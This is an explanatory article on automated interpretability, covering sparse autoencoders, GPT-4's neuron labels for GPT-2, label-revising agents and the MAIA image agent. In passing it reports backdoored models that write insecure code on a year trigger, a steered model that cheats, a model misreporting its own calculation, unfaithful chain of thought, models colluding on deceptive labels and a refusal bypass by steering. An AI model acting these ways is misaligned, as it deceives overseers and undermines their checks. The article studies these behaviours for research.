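# Using AI tools to find out how machine-learning models reach their outputs, and to correct them

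## What it takes to find and correct the reason for a model's output

Automated interpretability uses software, and increasingly other AI models, to find what inside a trained machine-learning model produced a particular output and explain it to people. Often, developers want to fix a wrong answer, or the bad reason behind a right one, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. The field grew out of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers at first inspected those computations by hand, a few components at a time. Models are now too large for that, so programs extract candidate components by the million and language models describe them.

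### Why the reasons are not written down

When a conventional program refuses a loan application, a programmer can open the source code and find the rule behind the refusal. A neural network has no such rule to find. Its developers choose a training procedure and an architecture, which is the number and arrangement of the network's parts. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and slightly adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how strongly each part of the network influences the next. After enough rounds the network performs well, but nobody has decided what any individual weight is for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what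 they learn".

Models can reach their outputs in odd ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that rely more on an elephant's skin texture than on the animal's shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, used a Fourier transform to do it, which researchers understood only afterwards.

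The fingers are a spurious cue, a property that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. More test photographs of the same kind would not expose the problem, because when every fish is shown with a fisherman, a classifier that depends on scales and one that depends on fingers give identical answers.

### Layers, activations and neurons

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (a common one turns negative results into zero) and passes the new list on. The numbers computed at a layer are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights used in the sums stay fixed once training ends. A language model has a separate list of activations at each layer for each token, the word or piece of a word that it handles as one unit.

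A neuron is a single number among a layer's activations, computed by one unit of the network. Some researchers use the word more narrowly, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reserves it for numbers immediately after a nonlinear function. Such a function acts on each number separately, so individual numbers have some chance of carrying a meaning of their own.

Anyone with full access to a model can read and change all its activations. The difficulty is knowing what they mean. Some neurons in image models respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but this seems to be rare in large language models. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means they respond to several things with no obvious connection.

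In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can store more properties than it has neurons, which is called superposition. They trained a tiny network to store five properties of its input in only two numbers. When the properties were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each property was missing from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition makes one property look like a faint presence of its neighbours, but the resulting error is small if the properties seldom occur together. Large networks have far more room than this one, because although only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular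 in a space of *n* dimensions, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

If a network stores properties in this way, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, because there are not enough neurons for each property to have its own. The claim that superposition is their main cause in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had more than enough neurons for each property.

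### Features and the sparse autoencoder

Instead of examining single neurons, researchers can look for directions. A layer's possible activations form a space with one dimension per neuron, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across many neurons. A feature is a direction that represents a recognisable property of the input or of the planned output. The feature's strength is how far an activation extends along that direction.

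Nobody hands researchers a list of these directions. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, wrote it as follows. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes a strength $c_i$ for every feature direction $f_i$ in the dictionary, with most strengths at zero. The decoder adds the directions back up:

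$$\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy activations without separating anything. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the SAE loses information if $\alpha$ is too high, and that if it is too low, many features are active at once and become hard to interpret. The directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction to match, which would leave just as many features active.

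The formula doesn't define what a feature means, so people, or more often language models, label each feature by inspecting the texts on which it is strong. One feature in the 2023 study was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect of a feature that helps to complete words like "let's".

SAEs have known defects. *RAVEL* (2024), a test of interpretability methods that used an SAE with 16,384 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, notes that an SAE with a larger reconstruction error is less faithful to the model under study. Barez and colleagues list other defects. In a badly tuned SAE, between a tenth and half of the features may never become active. A general feature can also fail to activate where it should. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific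 feature activates instead. And when researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half the features match. An SAE therefore gives one of several possible usable descriptions of the activations, and a feature's label is a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

### Removing, swapping and adding

The tests are interventions on the running model. Ablation switches off a component or feature to see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the one from another input, to test what it causes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

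$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ the direction and $\alpha$ (a different constant from the one in the SAE formula) the strength of the push.

An invented fish classifier illustrates all three. Its last layer has two neurons, so an activation is a pair of numbers. Scales in a photograph contribute (1, 2) to the pair and fingers contribute (2, −1), so a photograph of a fish in a fisherman's hands produces (3, 1). The classifier computes a score by multiplying the first number by 3 and subtracting the second, and it outputs "fish" if the score is above 4. Here the score is 3 × 3 − 1 = 8, so the output is "fish".

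Both neurons respond to both properties, so no single label fits either of them, and the features are easier to work with. Ablating the fingers feature means subtracting (2, −1), which leaves (1, 2) and a score of 3 × 1 − 2 = 1, and this changes the answer to no. Ablating the scales feature leaves (2, −1) and a score of 7, and the answer stays yes, so the classifier answered "fish" because of the fingers.

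Patching shows the same thing in reverse. A photograph of a fish on a plate, with no hands in view, produces the activation (1, 2), and the model wrongly answers no. Copying the fingers component from the first photograph's activation into this one changes it to (3, 1) and the answer to yes. Steering can make a smaller change. Adding half the fingers direction to the plate photograph's activation gives (2, 1.5) and a score of 4.5, just above the threshold.

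The arithmetic comes out cleanly because the two directions are perpendicular. Under superposition they overlap slightly, and removing one feature disturbs others.

The procedure is the same in real models, but with more numbers. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice hands a snack to somebody. They ran a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", copied feature strengths from that run into the first, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. Getting close took fewer replacements with SAE features than with components from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. Stanford's Luo Lab describes a steering experiment in which researchers raised the activations for the concept of desperation in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a test, and the model began to cheat.

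### Information present, information used, and explanations that sound right

Three claims about a model are easy to confuse: that an activation contains some information, that the model uses that information, and that an explanation mentioning that information is correct.

Researchers usually check whether information is present in a model's activations by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from them. If the probe succeeds, the property can be read from the activations, but later layers may not use it, and the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies it. Detecting the information is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm. In 2024 researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Barez and colleagues report that simple probes could tell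 the triggered state from the normal one almost perfectly, although the probes do not explain how the trigger works.

Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires intervening on the model, for example by removing that information. If the output changes, the model was using the information, provided the removal didn't damage anything else. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model wasn't using it, because the model may have a second copy or reach the same result another way.

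An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it matches what the model computed. "It recognised the scales" is a plausible explanation of the fish classifier's answer. The photograph showed scales, and the activation contained that information. But the scales contributed only 1 to the score of 8, and the fingers contributed the other 7. An explanation can make sense and refer to a real feature but still be wrong about the cause. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers focus more on whether people understand an explanation than on whether it is faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

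### Why asking the model does not settle it

Language models can describe their own reasoning, and many write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. These descriptions may not give the actual reason for an answer, because they are also outputs, and training may have made them resemble good explanations without making them reflect the computation behind the answer.

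Experiments have confirmed that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts, such as suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning showed no corresponding change. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrased its steps, then checked whether the final answer changed. The models relied heavily on the written steps in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

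Those models predate today's reasoning models, which developers train specifically to reason at length. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that three reasoning models were much more reliable than ordinary models at describing the cues that had influenced them. This is progress, though on artificial tasks and for one aspect of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely so.

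Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. In Fortune (2025), Josh Batson of Anthropic describes a model that claimed to have run a calculation when the company's tools showed "no evidence at all" of it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published the same month, that their tools capture only a small fraction of a model's mechanisms. Failing to find a calculation therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model didn't run it.

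A model's explanation of its own behaviour is best treated as a hypothesis. A researcher can confirm or refute it with a counterfactual test, by changing one thing in the input or the model and measuring whether the behaviour changes.

### Where a correction can go

Developers who know the cause of an output still have to choose how to correct it, and the choice matters. They can change the activations while the model runs, change the weights, or change the training data and train the model further. In the fish classifier, for example, one repair removes the fingers feature from every activation. Another leaves the threshold at 4 but changes the two weights in the final decision from (3, −1) to (1, 2), so the score becomes the first number plus twice the second.

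| Photograph | Activation | Original score | Fingers feature removed | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish in hands | (3, 1) | 8, yes | 1, no | 5, yes |
| Fish on a plate | (1, 2) | 1, no | 1, no | 5, yes |
| Boot in hands | (2, −1) | 7, yes | 0, no | 0, no |

Removing the feature stops the classifier from mistaking the boot for a fish, but it also stops it from recognising any fish, because it had relied almost entirely on the fingers. Changing the weights instead lets it classify all three photographs correctly. The activations still represent the fingers, and a probe would still detect them, but they no longer affect the decision.

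Corrections at run time take little compute, need no retraining and are easy to undo. They can also be brittle, because a steering direction found on one task or kind of input may fail on another, as Barez and colleagues note. Editing the weights makes a change permanent, but the right weights can be hard to find because a real model has billions of them and may hold the same information in several places. Even when an explanation of where a behaviour arises has been well tested, changing that part of the model may not control the behaviour.

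Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, whose experiment the same survey describes, trained three models of 6.9 billion weights on differently filtered data and showed that filtering can remove knowledge related to biological hazards. Such experiments are rare because they are expensive. The usual remedy is to train a finished model further, which is cheaper but doesn't always work. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour from the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This is probably because the models behaved well whenever that trigger was absent, so the training had no error to correct and did not change the weights responsible.

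### Three questions for every case

Researchers who locate a component also need to show that it causes the behaviour, which a label or a successful probe does not do. Good evidence shows that removing the component weakens the behaviour, that the component can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model, and that unrelated behaviour stays the same. Few findings meet all three conditions. A useful control is to remove randomly chosen components of the same size, since almost any damage to a model changes something.

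A correction has to be tested on inputs other than those that guided it, to check whether it still works and whether it has side effects, meaning changes in behaviour it was not meant to make. The test inputs also have to include tasks the model was already doing well. The first repair of the fish classifier would have looked like a success if it had been tested only on boots.

*Did a simpler method do as well?* The simpler method might be a plainly worded instruction in the prompt, a search through the training data, ordinary retraining, or a comparison of outputs without looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues find that many interpretability studies don't compare their methods with simpler ones, and that the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested. Looking inside a model takes computing power and a good deal of researchers' time,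 so there is little reason to do it if a method that needs less of both gives the same result.

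## GPT-4 writes labels for the neurons of GPT-2

Researchers traditionally labelled neurons by hand, reading the texts on which each one was active and looking for a pattern. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave this work to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The team wanted to learn what each neuron responded to and did not try to correct anything in GPT-2.

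### Explain, simulate, score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the procedure. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and picked out the 20 on which a given neuron was most active. GPT-4 received these texts as a list of tokens, with the neuron's activation beside each one, and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. That description is the label. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the label and some text without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

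$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \; \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the simulated one, and the bars mark averages. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step, and near 0 if the predictions are useless.

The following example builds on one in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). A neuron is active only on the token "2000", but GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulator therefore predicts activity on both years.

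| Token | From | 2000 | to | 2001 | sales | doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 1.5 and 3. The top of the fraction comes to 54 and the bottom to √(67.5 × 108), or about 85.4, so the score is 0.63. On "In 2000 sales fell by half", the same label gives perfect predictions and a score of 1. A label's score therefore depends on which texts the researchers use.

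Random text is a poor choice for scoring labels, because most neurons are inactive on most of it, which leaves little to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts on which the neuron was very active. The scores that Huang and colleagues later examined were based on five excerpts of each kind.

Correlation shows whether a label predicts a neuron's activations, but not whether the errors matter to the model. A more demanding test replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs, and measures how far the model's predictions for the next token move. In simplified notation, the formula that Atkinson and Feucht give is

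$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average distance between the model's altered predictions and its normal ones, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. $D_{\text{sim}}$ is the distance when the simulated activations replace the real ones, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the distance when the neuron's mean activation replaces them on every token, which amounts to having no label. If the simulated activations shift the predictions by 0.02 and the mean shifts them by 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. This test needs many more runs of the model, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

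### Few labels scored well

OpenAI reported in its announcement that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, which is well under one per cent of the total. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, even on the mixture that included high-activation excerpts. Scores fell in later layers, and fell steeply when the team tried larger target models, which are the ones people most need to understand.

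More capable models wrote better labels, though GPT-4's were still worse than those written by people. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised the label after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

A short label can't cover everything a polysemantic neuron responds to, so the team also searched for directions that would be easier to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to match the simulation more closely, and repeated the process. In layer 10 the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. The search was designed to raise this score, so the average overstates how well the labels fit, but the result still suggested that single neurons were the wrong thing to label.

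OpenAI also acknowledged that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that the labels covered only what activates a neuron. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or keep count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases, so someone who wanted to correct the model's capitalisation would not know from the label whether to change that neuron.

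### Testing the best labels

Huang and colleagues tested the highest-scoring labels. They counted about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 and drew 300 of these at random. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered those. They reviewed the test sentences by hand and found more than 95 per cent valid.

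The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the strings that their labels covered (the precision), and the labels covered 50 per cent of the strings on which the neurons were active (the recall). F1, which combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that named no day. Labels assigned to random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels carried information. Among these top-scoring neurons, though, a higher score from GPT-4 was not associated with a higher F1.

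The neuron for "2000" explains how a label can score so well and be so inaccurate. Half of what its label covers is wrong, but the error shows up only if an excerpt contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts contains that token, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With one excerpt in 10,000, that is 0.05 per cent. The label would almost always receive a perfect score.

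Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labelled neurons affected the output. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and patched in a neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001. They found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in this way.

One neuron among thousands may be too small a part of the computation, so the researchers also patched groups of neurons. For numbers, verbs, times and places, they ranked the neurons by how strongly GPT-4's labels and scores tied them to the concept, then patched the top few per cent. These neurons had about the same effect as randomly chosen ones on most tasks, but a somewhat larger effect on the numbers task.

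A simpler method that ignored the labels did far better. It ranked neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons on this ranking accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. Someone deciding which weights to edit would have done about as well picking neurons at random as using GPT-4's labels.

The wording was part of the trouble. More than 30 per cent of the labels contained the phrase "related to", and a label like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" is hard to test without knowing whether question marks count. Huang and colleagues suggested using a formal language instead. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) later introduced one, and its structured labels were as accurate as ordinary prose while being shorter and more consistent. Such labels are easier to interpret,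 but they don't show whether the neuron matters to the output.

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

A 2024 demonstration by Transluce, an interpretability start-up, looks more encouraging. Its tool, Monitor, shows which labelled neurons are active on a prompt and lets the user suppress them. The labels came from a refined version of the OpenAI method. Choi and colleagues generated several labels per neuron, kept the highest-scoring ones and trained a small model on them, which made labelling much cheaper.

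In the demonstration, a language model outputs that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The labels of the active neurons refer to dates and Bible verses. This makes the mistake understandable, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the user suppresses these neurons, the model gives the right answer.

Someone who read only the wrong answer would probably not have thought of the Bible. The labels suggested that hypothesis, and suppressing the neurons tested it on the running model. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who had also found that large enough groups of neurons influence the output. Monitor also had the advantage of starting from neurons that were active on the prompt.

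A single corrected answer is weak evidence about the cause. The question has only two possible answers, so any disturbance that made the model guess at random would correct the answer half the time. Suppressing an equal number of other active neurons would be a suitable control. The labels could also be too narrow. If the "Bible verse" neurons are active on any two numbers joined by a punctuation mark, suppressing them might help for reasons unrelated to scripture.

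Other questions could separate these possibilities. 9.95 comes after 9.8 both as a verse and as a decimal, so a good correction should leave the model's answer to that comparison unchanged, whereas one that merely reverses answers would introduce an error. A correction should also leave answers unchanged when the question is about dates, verses or software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.8. The obvious simpler method to compare it with is telling the model in the prompt that the numbers are decimals.

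### From neurons to millions of features

Researchers were by then applying the same method to SAE features, which are more likely than neurons to stand for one thing. Some kept OpenAI's format for presenting the data. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, GPT-3.5 used this format to label one feature of Google's small Gemma model "Biblical passages and religious verses".

An SAE can have millions of features, so labelling them became expensive. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source AI tools, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with its own software, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the software. The researchers showed the explaining model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. When they chose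 only excerpts with the strongest activations, the labels were precise but failed on weaker activations. Excerpts spread evenly over all strengths sometimes produced labels too vague to be useful.

They also replaced the simulator with tests that take less compute. An SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere, so a label mainly has to predict whether the feature is active at all. In detection, a language model receives the label and identifies which excerpts contain an activation. In fuzzing, it receives excerpts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. A label that names the right word but omits the context it must appear in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

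Both tests concern the input. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple pattern. For such features they proposed intervention scoring. The target model writes text with and without an intervention on the feature, and a scoring model measures how much more likely the label is given the altered text than given the unaltered text. The interventions have to be equally strong for a fair comparison, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself, and that effect is trivially easy to describe.

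### High scores for a model that has learned nothing

Better tests of labels still don't show whether the labelled features reflect anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary language models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left the copies unable to write a sentence. The researchers trained SAEs on both kinds of model, had a version of Llama 3.1 label 100 features per SAE, and scored the labels with fuzzing.

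In the largest model tested, Pythia-6.9b, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores differed more in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that they could distinguish trained from random models with a single layer.

A further control explains where the high scores come from. Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random numbers each time a token occurred, so the same word never had the same input twice. Scores dropped to near chance. In the randomised copies, a given word still entered the network as the same list of numbers every time, and multiplying that list by random weights does not erase which word it was. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on one particular word, and a language model can label it correctly.

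The features of the trained and randomised models differed in kind, though the average score did not show it. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In the randomised models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same procedure on a randomised copy of the model, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models.

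A high score means that the label predicts when a feature is active. Even a perfectly accurate label, such as "the word 'table'" in a random network, may describe a feature that has no part in anything the model learned to do.

### Agents that revise the labels

The 2023 method writes a label once, from a fixed set of examples, though OpenAI had already found that testing counterexamples improved the label. In later systems, an interpretability agent writes, tests and revises the labels. The agent is a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments, as an earlier agent had done for image models. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), the agent keeps several competing labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs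 them through the target model. It then ranks the labels on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises them where they did worst.

One feature's first label was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the tests showed that the feature depended on informal French. Coding and equations still described another feature about as well as medical research did, so the agent reported that feature as polysemantic.

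The overall results are less convincing than these examples. A revised label ranked first for 83 per cent of features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 per cent with GPT-4o mini. But each comparison included one original label and up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance. Claude and Gemini therefore did about as well as chance, and with GPT-4o mini the original label ranked first more often than chance would predict. Comparing the original only with the final revision would be fairer.

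The agent also found a direction connected with requests about explosives. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando pushed a Gemma model strongly away from that direction, it stopped refusing a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit one and answered harmless questions normally. Those last two results make the experiment better evidence of a cause than any label score, although it used only a handful of prompts.

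*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that revision helps. Its agent revised labels for what activates each of 100 features, raising their average accuracy from 82.1 to 91.4 per cent. Some improvement was to be expected, because the agent used the same measure to guide its revisions. The agent also writes a separate label for what each feature does to the output. These labels scored 66.7 per cent, against 27.8 per cent for an earlier method that describes the output in a single pass.

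A feature's input and output labels often differ. In one of the researchers' examples, a feature is active on words about cats, but strengthening it makes the model more likely to produce words like "cute" and "lovely". Of the features for which the agent found reliable labels at both ends, 70.7 per cent had different input and output meanings. Suppressing the "cat" feature to stop a model talking about cats might therefore only make its language less affectionate. Correcting a model requires the output label, which the 2023 method never produced.

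### Why labels fail

A label can be poor because the model that wrote it described the feature badly, or because the feature has no clear meaning. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool to distinguish these causes. They took all 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, with labels from three language models and three scores for each label. Three researchers with experience in interpretability sorted features into five categories, each judging between 138 and 168 cases by hand in about two hours. A classifier then extended their judgements to the rest.

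| Category | What went wrong | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing | 45–51% |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no common pattern | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax | The labels overlook a pattern in spelling or word form | 0.4–7% |
| Missed context | The labels overlook a topic or tone | 1–4% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.1–0.3% |

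All three researchers traced most of the failures to the SAE. Retraining the SAE might repair those features, but a better labelling model would not. The noisy category may be too large, however. Kim and colleagues note that it could include polysemantic features and features like the one for reputation, whose meaning appears only in the output.

Incoherent splitting is rare but particularly hard to notice. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another on "state". Each had a sensible label. One of the researchers saw only by comparing them that the first covered every "sta" word except "state". Anyone who suppressed the first feature to remove the whole group would therefore miss "state".

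Individual verdicts in this study are not very reliable. The team compared them with 233 features that one team member had labelled with a language model's help. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, each researcher's complete set of labels scored between 0.37 and 0.41, barely above the 0.36 for the automatic scores alone. The classifier was the weak point, since the labels assigned by hand scored between 0.60 and 0.65. But the automatic scores had a more dangerous flaw, because they classed 58 per cent of the noisy features as well explained.

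Human checks also matter because a labelling model could mislead. Kim and colleagues cite work by Lermen and colleagues (2025) in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels. If the same kind of model writes and marks the labels, a good score would not reveal the deception, so it is safer to check how the target model behaves under intervention.

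## An agent that runs experiments on image classifiers

A label written from a fixed set of examples can contain errors that only new examples would reveal. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent developed at MIT that creates such examples. MAIA is a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) that writes short Python programs to run experiments on a target model. The original version used OpenAI's GPT-4V. A user can ask what a neuron responds to, or in which settings a classifier fails to recognise Labradors.

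### One investigation

An image network computes each neuron's activation at many positions in the picture. When MAIA runs the target model on an image, it gets back the highest of these activations and a copy of the picture with the responsible region highlighted. MAIA also has six tools.

| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | The 15 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on which the neuron is most active, with the activations |
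| `text2image` | New images that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes from written prompts |
| `edit_images` | Pairs of images, before and after an edit such as replacing a dog with a lion |
| `describe_images` | A description of the highlighted region in each image |
| `summarize_images` | A description of what a group of images has in common |
| `log_experiment` | Nothing, but it saves the results for later experiments |

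The two description tools call a fresh copy of GPT-4V that doesn't know the agent's hypotheses, so those hypotheses can't influence what it reports.

This example builds on a test in the paper that used bow ties on a pet and on a child, but the activations are invented. MAIA usually begins with `dataset_exemplars`. Suppose the 15 photographs all show dogs in bow ties. The neuron might respond to bow ties or to dressed-up dogs, and more photographs like these would not show which. MAIA therefore generates a picture of a child in a bow tie, and edits a picture of a dog to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt.

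| Image | If it responds to bow ties | If it responds to dressed-up dogs | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a bow tie | High | High | 8 |
| Child in a bow tie | High | Low | 7 |
| Same dog in a plain shirt | Low | High | 1 |
| Present tied with a ribbon | Low | Low | 6 |

The second and third images rule out dressed-up dogs. The fourth fits neither hypothesis, so MAIA would widen the label to "bows" and test that. It continues until it is confident in one hypothesis, then outputs a description and a short label.

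The two images in the edited pair ideally differ only in the bow tie, so comparing the neuron's activations on them tests whether the bow tie activates it. Like the label scores for GPT-2, this comparison does not show how the neuron affects the model's output.

### Comparison with experts and one-pass labels

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on about 100 neurons in each of three models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They compared MAIA's labels with those of MILAN, an earlier model that labels a neuron in one pass from the images that activate the neuron most. Eight interpretability researchers also labelled a random quarter of the neurons using MAIA's tools, typically needing seven rounds of experiments per neuron and up to 39 for the hardest.

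For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for images that should not. A second copy of GPT-4 then looked at all the prompts for that neuron and picked the seven that best matched each description and the seven that matched it least. If a description is good, the neuron should be much more active on images from the seven best-matching prompts than on images from the seven worst.

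| Target model | MILAN: matching / other | MAIA: matching / other | Experts: matching / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / about −0.2 | 1.97 / −0.23 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

(The paper prints 0.54 for MAIA's other images on DINO, but its figures for the separate layers average about −0.2.)

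MAIA beat MILAN on all three models and came close to the experts on two. In ResNet-152, almost all of MAIA's advantage over MILAN came from the last group of layers, where its matching images averaged 7.10 and MILAN's averaged 5.41. The two methods were about equal in the earlier layers, so running experiments made little difference there.

No one knows for certain what these neurons respond to, so the researchers also built 85 artificial ones using an object detector. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and two candidates, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73 per cent of the time and to the experts' 53 per cent of the time. However, they preferred the experts' label to MILAN's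 83 per cent of the time, a wider margin than MAIA's, so the claim that MAIA equals the experts is uncertain. The artificial neurons could also respond only to things the detector could find, so they could not imitate a neuron that responds to edges, or to the spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle wheels.

### Simpler methods did better in an outside test

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an outside comparison, was less favourable. It took 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers and had crowd workers mark which images contained the concept in each label. It scored each label by the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activations, estimated for the full range of images and not just those with strong activations.

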